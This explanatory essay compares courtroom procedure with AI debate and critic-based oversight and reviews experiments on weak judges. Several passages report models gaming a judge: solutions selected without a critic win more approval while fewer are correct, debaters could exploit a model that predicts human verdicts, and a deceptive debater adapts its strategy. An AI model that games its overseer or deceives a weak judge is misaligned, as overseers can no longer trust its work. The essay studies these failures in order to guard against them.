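# Failures of adversarial legal systems and their counterparts in oversight by several AI models

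## What do a courtroom and a contest between AI models have in common?

In an adversarial legal system, opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides. It is the main system in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Many other countries, including France, lean towards an inquisitorial system, in which the judge directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. Since 2018, AI researchers have borrowed the adversarial approach to check the work of AI systems. In this method, called multi-model oversight, other models, or copies of the same one, argue about an answer or criticise it in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model.

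Lawyers have had centuries to learn how adversarial procedures fail, while AI researchers have had about eight years. The more similar trials and contests between AI models are in their underlying structure, the more of the lawyers' experience applies to AI.

### Two cases in court

In an invented lawsuit, a bakery owner sues the manufacturer of an oven that caught fire. She begins by filing a complaint. According to *Civil Cases*, the U.S. Courts' public guide to federal procedure, the complaint must describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has power over the case and ask for a remedy. In the next stage, discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents. The owner gets the manufacturer's test reports, and the manufacturer gets her cleaning records. Lawyers may also question witnesses under oath before the trial, while a court reporter records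 every word. Much of the fact-finding happens during discovery, and the two sides do it rather than the judge.

The case may well end before trial. Judges encourage the parties to settle, to save expense and delay, and the parties often do. A judge can also decide the case without a trial if the two sides have no real dispute about the facts that matter, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explains in its flow chart of a civil case. Otherwise, both sides present their witnesses and arguments to a jury, the court enters a judgment, and the loser may appeal.

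The government brings criminal cases. In federal court, a prosecutor presents evidence to a grand jury, which decides whether it justifies a trial, and the defendant then enters a plea. The U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* reports that more than 90 percent of defendants plead guilty. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for dropped charges or a recommendation of leniency, and a judge must approve the terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *criminal procedures*. Criminal cases also have discovery, but in a narrower form that protects informants and witnesses.

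In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a murder case that began in the Maryland state courts. According to the state's witnesses, Jeremiah Sweeney was arguing with neighbours about stolen marijuana when he shot at them, missed and killed a bystander about 75 yards away. The main question at trial was whether he could have fired the fatal shot, given where he stood and the angle of the wound. After the prosecution had finished its case, one juror visited the scene on his own and told the other jurors. They told the court, and both sides agreed to dismiss him and continue with the remaining eleven, who convicted Sweeney of second-degree murder. After losing his appeal, Sweeney argued that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned about the visit. A state court and a federal district court rejected this argument. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court,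 ordered a new trial on a broader ground, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in November 2025 because Sweeney had never raised that claim and the state had never had a chance to answer it.

The juror and the appeals court erred in much the same way, by looking for something the parties had not brought. Under the principle of party presentation, the parties frame the issues and supply the evidence, and the judge decides on what they bring. In *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court said this principle distinguishes adversarial justice from the inquisitorial kind. It reversed the Fourth Circuit again, this time for asking whether a federal complaints system still worked as Congress intended, a question neither side had raised. In an inquisitorial system, the juror's search would have been part of the judge's job. Even adversarial courts don't always follow the principle.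 JD Supra's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* notes that for nearly every issue a party lost by failing to raise it, some other court has decided such an issue anyway.

A judge who may consider only the evidence the parties present will sometimes find it evenly balanced, and the burden of proof then decides who loses. The bakery's owner must show that the manufacturer is more likely than not responsible, so if the evidence is even, the manufacturer wins. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. The standard of proof affects which errors are more common. The criminal standard accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison.

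### Supervisors who know less than the model

Developers shape a model's behaviour in large part by reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The method is only as good as the scores. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can judge on sight. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle.

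Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skills and time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if judges cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will favour answers that sound true.

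Michael and colleagues, who compare AI debate with litigation directly, consider replacing the two AI advocates with a neutral AI investigating magistrate. They argue that the magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and how to give a model that incentive is the problem they are trying to solve. A contest is less demanding because each side only has to aim at winning, and developers know how to train for that.

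### Four protocols

Irving and colleagues described debate as a game between two models. Both read a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner. The payoff is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses, and each model learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

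In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI models debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two sides chose to contest, not a full survey of beaches and temperatures. Irving and colleagues hope that this is enough because they assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

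"AI Safety via Debate" lets the models choose their own answers, even the same one, and counts this as a difference from legal argument because no model has to defend a falsehood. Many experimenters assign the answers instead, because a judge's accuracy is easier to measure with one right side and one wrong side. Michael and colleagues had human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, defend assigned answers to questions about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. The judge saw their statements and short quotations from the story, could question them, and gave a probability for each answer every round. A debater whose answer ended with probability *p* scored log₂ *p*, which is about −0.5 for a probability of 0.7 and −1.7 for 0.3. The judge scored log₂ of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This gave judges a reason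 to report their real doubts and to stop once another round seemed unlikely to help.

In a **proposer and critic** setup, one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, while a critic said whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic was free to agree, both sides could win or both could lose. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the verdicts would be as training labels, but did not train any model on them.

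In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and, in a second role, short critiques of them. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight rulings favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to make the strongest case against whatever it read. The reward rule was the same under both, so even a critic told to confirm correct solutions received a higher reward each time the judge rejected one.

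In **consultancy**, a single model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Researchers use this mainly as a comparison, to see what an opponent adds. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant had to persuade the judge of an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions, and the consultant could write twice as much as a debater, so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 74 percent of consultancies and 84 percent of debates. Part of that gap may come from making the consultant defend wrong answers so often, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports criticism of assigned-answer consultancy as a benchmark. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it reached itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept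 a chatbot's answer is judging a consultancy.

In a **prosecutor-defender** setup, one model must argue that an output or action is faulty, and another must defend it. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup but calls the roles attacker and defender. The system takes a chatbot's reply and retrieves passages from a written policy, such as OpenAI's usage rules. The attacker argues that the reply breaks the policy or could lead to real harm. The defender argues that it complies, that an exemption applies, or that the information is available elsewhere. After two rounds, a judge model reads the whole exchange and scores the reply from 1 to 3 for breach of policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. This works like a burden of proof, since the attacker cannot get an "unsafe" verdict without a 3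 on at least one count. The judge also names a winner of the argument, but neither side is rewarded for winning, because no training follows. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) mentions another system modelled on a courtroom, CourtEval, which rates AI-written text.

### Two uses for a verdict

Irving and colleagues meant the verdict to be a training reward. Once training is over, the model can answer users without a debate. CourtGuard instead uses its verdict to check a single output, without changing the models. Buhl and colleagues would continue training during deployment to keep the error rate from rising.

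A weakness in the judge does more harm when its verdicts are used as a training reward than when they are used to check individual replies. A mistaken check lets through one bad reply, but training strengthens whatever won, so the model learns to repeat what the judge regularly approves by mistake. In the runs where Kenton and colleagues left out the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. A court's verdict looks more like the one-off check, although lawyers do remember what worked on a particular judge.

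### Where the roles match and where they differ

| In court | In multi-model oversight | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff or prosecutor | Critic, prosecutor, or one of two debaters | Often a copy of the model on the other side |
| Defendant | Proposer, defender, or the other debater | No money or liberty at stake, at most a training reward |
| Lawyer | No separate role; the model is both party and advocate | No client and no professional duty to the court |
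| Judge and jury | A human or a usually weaker model | The designer can choose the judge and poll it repeatedly |
| Witnesses and exhibits | Quotations, source documents, the answer itself | No oath and no perjury law |
| Complaint or charge | The question, or the output under review | The designer picks it; nobody has to feel wronged |
| Discovery | Usually none | Each side's hidden reasoning normally stays hidden |
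| Settlement or plea | Usually none; a critic that agrees comes closest | The judge still rules |
| Burden of proof | A scoring threshold, or the judge's habit when unsure | The designer can move the threshold at will |
| Damages or sentence | A training reward, or rejection of the output | The designer sets the amount |
| Appeal | A fresh contest | Thousands of reruns are practical |

The first difference is that the opponents are often one model under two sets of instructions, as in both CourtGuard and Kenton and colleagues' training. Irving and colleagues recommended this to keep the sides equally strong. Sharing a model probably also means that the opponents overlook the same things, which is less of a worry with rival law firms.

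The designer of a debate between AI models can control the debaters' rewards, a tool that no court has. A losing litigant has reason to gamble on a desperate argument, and so does a losing debater who is rewarded only for winning. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score between −1 and 1, which removes the incentive to take gambles that worsen the average result.

A researcher can rerun a debate between AI models on the same question, with the speaking order reversed or with another judge, and count how often it fails. The choice of judge matters a good deal. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85 to 90 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though chance could explain the drop (p = .068). Courts usually try a case only once,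 so their critics have to rely on less clear evidence from appeals, exonerations and surveys.

A lawyer who lies to a court can lose the licence to practise, and a witness who lies can go to prison, but a debating model risks only losing the debate. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that judges punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposes. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to do this, but the judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. Their software also marked verbatim quotations from the story, so debaters could not pass off forged ones as genuine. This guards against forged quotations better than an oath does, although debaters could still quote selectively.

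### A test for each failure

Trials and AI debates differ in so many ways that a likeness between a bad trial and a bad debate proves little. It is more useful to ask what causes the failure in court, whether that cause exists in the AI protocol, and whether an experiment has shown the failure in that protocol.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A failure *carries over* if the same cause operates in the AI protocol and leads to the same kind of bad outcome. It *carries over in changed form* if the cause is present but works by another route, appears only under some designs, or causes harm elsewhere. It *does not carry over* if the cause is missing, or if experiments in which it could have produced the failure found none. If nobody has run the experiment, the verdict is based on the cause alone and deserves less confidence.

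Michael and colleagues list delay among the standard complaints about litigation: because human time is scarce, trials grow so long and costly that people give them up. This shortage almost disappears when AI models both debate and judge, and Kenton and colleagues routinely had their judge rule eight times on every exchange. With human judges the process is slow again, and Michael and colleagues needed 19 participants and the months from February to August 2023 to collect their debates. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, which would then judge most debates itself. That would remove the delay, but the debaters may learn to exploit cases where the model predicts human verdicts poorly. The shortage of time that leads litigants to give up in court can therefore lower the quality of the judge in AI oversight.

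## When do opposing advocates lead a judge to the truth?

Economists who model trials have found that two self-interested advocates can lead even a naive judge to the right decision, but only under fairly strict conditions. The judge must be able to check the evidence. Each side must be able to find the facts that help it about as easily as its opponent can. The two sides must want opposite results, since otherwise neither has a reason to expose what the other hides. And the judge must not consistently give one side's evidence extra weight. Many failures of real courts begin when one of these conditions is not met.

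### How one-sided evidence can cancel out

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. The parties in their model can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, gives the example of a seller who proves that a product meets one standard but doesn't mention a stricter one that it fails.

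The oven manufacturer in the bakery lawsuit could do the same with its test reports. An experienced judge might wonder why the manufacturer showed only the easier test. A naive judge wouldn't, but the bakery's owner gains by bringing up the harder test, so the judge hears about it anyway. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests conflict enough, a naive judge reaches the same decision as a fully informed one. In the bakery case, this happens only if the owner has the report on the harder test.

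Most evidence is less clear-cut than a failed test. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, treated it as a series of coin flips. Suppose heads favors the owner, tails favors the manufacturer, and the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A fully informed jury would award the owner 60 percent of her claim. Both sides know the odds, but the jury doesn't. Each side pays for its own flips and shows the jury only the ones that help its case. The jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample.

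If each side flips 100 times, the owner will show about 60 heads and the manufacturer about 40 tails. The jury correctly concludes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, even though the two sides have hidden half of their flips.

Nobody makes the two sides flip equally often, but a simplified version of the model shows why they would. If the jury sees *H* heads and *T* tails, it awards the fraction *H*/(*H* + *T*) of a claim worth *S*. One more flip by the owner adds 0.6 heads on average, which raises the award by about 0.6*ST*/(*H* + *T*)². One more flip by the manufacturer adds 0.4 tails on average, which lowers the award by about 0.4*SH*/(*H* + *T*)². Each side keeps flipping until another flip would cost more than it gains. If both pay the same price per flip, they stop where 0.6*T* = 0.4*H*. Heads then make up exactly 60 percent of what the jury sees. Because the owner has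 the better case, she needs fewer flips to get a head than the manufacturer needs to get a tail, so her evidence is cheaper to find.

The jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's model is biased as well as naive. A jury that favours the manufacturer behaves as if it had already seen some tails, say 10, so the manufacturer has less reason to pay for real ones. Suppose each side would flip 100 times before an unbiased jury. Before the biased jury, the owner still flips 100 times and shows 60 heads, but the manufacturer stops at 75 flips and shows 30 tails. The jury adds its 10 imaginary tails to make 40, and again arrives at 60 percent.

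Froeb and Kobayashi's result, however, holds only if both sides choose to produce evidence. If the jury starts with 60 imaginary tails, for example, the manufacturer does best by producing no evidence, and the owner can only bring the jury up to about 51 percent.

Some kinds of bias don't cancel out even then. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) studied a jury whose bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it. They found that adversarial presentation can make a jury's initial bias worse. In the simplified model, if the jury counts every tail twice, 60 heads and 40 tails look like 60 against 80, and the owner gets 43 percent. More flipping doesn't help her, because the manufacturer's flips have also become more valuable. Halving the price of the manufacturer's flips also brings the award down to 43 percent.

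Botelho objects that all these models assume the court follows one fixed rule. A real court knows that lawyers select their evidence, and it may discount what they say, so a lawyer can sometimes gain by being moderate. Plaintiffs often prefer a conservative damage estimate that the court will probably accept to an inflated one that it may not believe. In Botelho's own model, the court can rely on both parties, on one of them or on an expert it appoints, and the parties' best strategies depend on what they expect it to do. A weaker AI model that judges every debate under the same instructions is probably closer to a court with a fixed rule than to Botelho's court.

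### Should the judge investigate instead?

The legal historian John Langbein made a well-known case for judge-led investigation in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). In German civil courts, the judge leads the questioning of witnesses and chooses the experts, while the lawyers propose evidence and argue about the law. Langbein argued that this gives the parties less chance to coach witnesses or shop for friendly experts. The judge can also start with the question most likely to decide the case, and stop there if the answer is clear.

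An older experiment gives some support to his distrust of partisan fact-gathering. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had people play lawyers who gathered facts either for a client or for the court. When the facts ran against the client, the client's lawyer searched harder than a lawyer working for the court, which made the case look more even than it was. In the coin model, the same thing can happen if the coin lands heads only 25 percent of the time. If the owner flips 300 times and the manufacturer flips 100 times, each side can show 75 favourable flips. The owner in the model would never flip that often, because at that rate heads cost her too much, but people with weak cases seem to be willing to spend more than the model predicts.

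One reply to Langbein is that a neutral investigator may not look hard enough. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) analysed this as a problem of pay. Suppose an investigator can look for evidence that helps the owner, for evidence that helps the manufacturer, or for both, and that each search succeeds half the time. The employer can't watch the investigator work, so it pays only if the inquiry ends in a finding for one side. Evidence on both sides, or on neither, leads to no finding.

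An investigator who searches for evidence on one side has a 50 percent chance of being paid. Searching on both sides leaves that chance unchanged, because the second search is as likely to spoil a finding as to produce one, so the investigator has no reason to do it. If two advocates are each paid when their own side wins, an advocate who searches wins 25 percent of the time against an opponent who also searches, and one who doesn't search never wins. Both will therefore search if the pay is high enough. The AI investigating magistrate that Michael and colleagues considered would also have no reason to search on both sides.

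Shin argues in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. One advantage is that the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party that probably knows more and count that party's silence against it.

Suppose the manufacturer is at fault in half of all oven fires. When it isn't at fault, it can prove this 90 percent of the time. When it is at fault, the owner can prove it only 50 percent of the time. If neither side proves anything, the odds are five to one that the manufacturer is at fault, so the judge should rule for the owner. The judge is then wrong only when an innocent manufacturer has no proof, which happens in 5 percent of cases. Now suppose a neutral investigator finds the truth 70 percent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates. The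 investigator has to guess in the other 30 percent of cases and gets half of those wrong, or 15 percent of all cases.

In this example, the advantage disappears if both parties can prove their case equally often, because the judge then learns nothing from a party's silence. Two copies of the same AI model come close to this, since they have usually read the same material and can find the same arguments. A judge therefore can't learn much from which of them stays silent.

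The case for two advocates is also weaker when only one party knows a fact. In laboratory comparisons by Block and colleagues (2000), which procedure uncovered more hidden facts depended on whether the other party had any hint of them. A lawyer who has never heard of a second fire test is unlikely to ask about it.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure is better in general. They describe the inquisitorial judge as taking the average of a sample, and the adversarial judge as comparing each side's most favourable piece of evidence. In their model, the parties are better informed than the inquisitorial judge but less neutral. Comparing extremes works well when evidence can stray only a limited distance from the truth, but badly when a search sometimes turns up a freak result, because the side it favours will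 present it.

Richard Posner, a U.S. appeals judge and economist of law, answered the admirers of European courts more directly. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), he concedes that the American system is "neither cheap nor highly accurate" but thinks it may be no worse than the realistic alternatives. He argues that public scrutiny makes the failures of American trials well known, so comparisons with systems that get less scrutiny are unfair. He also thinks widespread plea bargaining makes the American system look less efficient than it is. None of this shows that American verdicts are more accurate than German ones, and neither side had good data on that.

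Posner points out that the first pieces of evidence usually help most, and each further piece adds less. In one of his formulas, a court with *x* units of evidence decides correctly with probability *x*/(*x* + 1). If a correct decision is worth 100 times as much as a unit of evidence costs, the court should stop after nine units, when it has a 90 percent chance of being right. A tenth unit would add less than one percentage point, which is worth less than the unit costs.

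### Why a weak judge could referee strong debaters

Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they also supported debate with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The result replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

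A fast algorithm working alone can solve the problems in a class called P. If a stronger model gives it an answer to check, it can handle a larger class, NP. Irving and colleagues let a second model, Bob, reply to the first, Alice. Alice then wins if she has an opening statement *x* that persuades the judge whatever reply *y* Bob gives. In symbols, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

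Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split her count between the lower and upper halves. The lower half contains four primes and the upper half two, so she has to lie about at least one of them. Suppose she says four and three. Bob challenges the upper half, and after two more splits she is claiming that either 15 or 16 is prime and has to say which. Whichever she picks, the judge can see that it isn't prime. The judge has checked some additions and a single number instead of all sixteen. For a range of about a billion numbers, the same method needs only 30 splits.

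The result depends on Bob always knowing which half contains the lie. If he challenges the wrong half, Alice can defend it honestly and win. The proof also assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result still shows that a debate can settle questions a weak judge couldn't settle alone.

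The debaters also need something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. Milgrom and Roberts make the same assumption when they let parties withhold facts but not invent them.

Irving and colleagues' first experiment met most of these requirements. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six pixels picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing three pixels each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could fake a pixel. Each player simulated 10,000 continuations before every move, so they played close to perfectly. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though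 a win required beating all nine possible false digits. The judge therefore did better with pixels chosen by two opposing players than with a random sample, much as Froeb and Kobayashi's model would suggest.

The liar had to choose a false digit before the first move. When Irving and colleagues let the liar adapt instead, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 percent. With only four pixels, it fell from 85.2 to 59.7 percent.

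### Does debate between AI models help?

Experiments with language models have given less consistent results. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see all the material, debate offered little over letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate had worked better when it concerned a text hidden from the judge, but the judge had more to learn in that case.

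In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate succeeds or fails. They extended their tests of a proposer and a critic from code and logic puzzles to mathematics, which gave eight combinations of task and models. The judge saw everything the critic saw.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Plain accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. On solutions by Claude Opus 4.6, such a judge would be right 60.8 percent of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. In the table, the first model in each pair argues and the second judges.

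| Task | Models | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (could be chance) |
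| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (could be chance) |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 6 to 16 points of macro-F1. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved. But consultancy is a weak baseline. On mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the consultant's explanations than after seeing the bare solution. Debate improved on the bare solution there by about 5 points for the larger Qwen pair and not at all for gpt-oss. On logic, and on code with the larger Qwen pair, debate clearly beat the bare solution too.

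A reader of the post made two objections. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges agree less often in debates. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy gains in the last column and with a second measure, Youden's J, which is zero for a judge who guesses at random. All five improvements held up. The second objection was that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary, and that the setup is closer to a grader with an assistant. Elasky and colleagues accepted this description. Their results are good evidence for the value of an informed second opinion, but weaker evidence on whether it has to come from an opponent.

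Rebuttals also made little difference. A judge who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement did about as well as one who read the whole exchange. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the short version scored 0.846 and the full debate 0.833. In Posner's terms, the debate should have stopped after the first critique. More one-sided argument did not substitute for that critique, since giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap on code.

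The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. On code, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the two sides. Even the better judges depended heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so their mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap.

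Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a low-compute imitation of training to test whether a critic trained to win does better than one that simply gives its opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. A weaker model scored the combinations. The group imitated a proposer trained to win by choosing the highest-scoring solution from a random handful, and imitated a trained critic by choosing the most damaging critique.

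Arcadia Alignment found that, without a critic, choosing programming solutions by the judge's score raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts on a given solution, while Arcadia Alignment measured whether the winning solutions were correct, so their results don't contradict each other.

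Arcadia Alignment treats the result on critics as inconclusive. The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and choosing only the top critiques makes the estimates noisier. The critics also had to write without private reasoning. They often listed several supposed flaws and retracted them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Real training might stop critics from doing this.

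### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Froeb and Kobayashi's model predicts that two competing advocates will correct a jury's initial bias, as long as both produce evidence. Irving and colleagues were less sure that debate would correct a human judge's bias. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind, because people tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion.

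Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of their human judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate helped, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each result comes from only a fraction of the 507 judgments collected across the five human experiments.

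Confident judges were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 percent chose correctly, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A designer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but only 27.6 percent of judgments were that confident.

AI judges responded differently. Carro and colleagues instructed some to begin with a true belief and others with a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. Accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent among judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent among those given the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of judges given the false belief from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5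 percent even without an assigned belief. The researchers told judges to keep to their assigned perspective unless they heard strong reasons to revise it, so some of the judges' resistance to changing their minds may have come from following instructions.

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might correct one another's biases, and this worked with human judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

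No form of voting significantly improved the results of AI judges, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. The copies tended to adopt the majority view, whether or not it was right. When they could keep their own opinions, a copy that alone held the correct view abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time.

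This pattern reversed when panels mixed different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges on these panels different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

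## Does the side with more resources win?

Two opposed advocates can inform a naive judge only if neither can search for evidence and argue much more easily than the other. Courts rarely ensure this. For example, a company with its own legal department may face someone who has never been inside a courtroom.

### Litigants who come back

Suppose the oven manufacturer in the bakery lawsuit faces a dozen fire claims a year, while the bakery's owner will probably go to court once in her life. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) calls parties like the manufacturer repeat players and parties like the owner one-shotters. It lists nine advantages that repeat players have whether or not they are right.

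A frequent litigant has some advantages before any dispute begins. A manufacturer that has been sued over fires, for example, knows how those lawsuits arose, so it can word its warranty and keep its records with the next one in mind. It has specialists at hand and can reuse work from old cases, which makes each new case cheap to start. Its lawyers also get to know the court staff. Galanter quotes a study of debt collection in which a court clerk scheduled hearings to suit the heaviest users. The clerk knew the creditor but not the debtor, and also seemed more willing to believe the creditor.

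The manufacturer has other advantages in bargaining. If it says it will never pay more than $40,000, the owner has reason to believe it, because paying more would encourage later claimants. The manufacturer can also tolerate more risk. Say the owner has a two-in-three chance of winning $90,000. Her claim is worth $60,000 on average, but a loss might close the bakery, so she may accept $40,000. No single case can ruin the manufacturer, so it can focus on its average result, and it saves an average of $20,000 each time someone settles on those terms.

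The remaining advantages concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby for rules that favor it, fight a case to set a precedent, or pay to avoid a bad one. Galanter cites car manufacturers that could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dispute with a dealer that they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. Repeat players also learn which rules change what happens in practice, and they can pay for the follow-up needed to put a useful rule into effect.

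Galanter distinguished repeat players from the rich. Police may arrest the same homeless alcoholic dozens of times, and he gains almost nothing from the experience, while a wealthy person may face a criminal charge only once. One-shotters even have an advantage, because they don't expect to deal with the opponent again and so can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisals.

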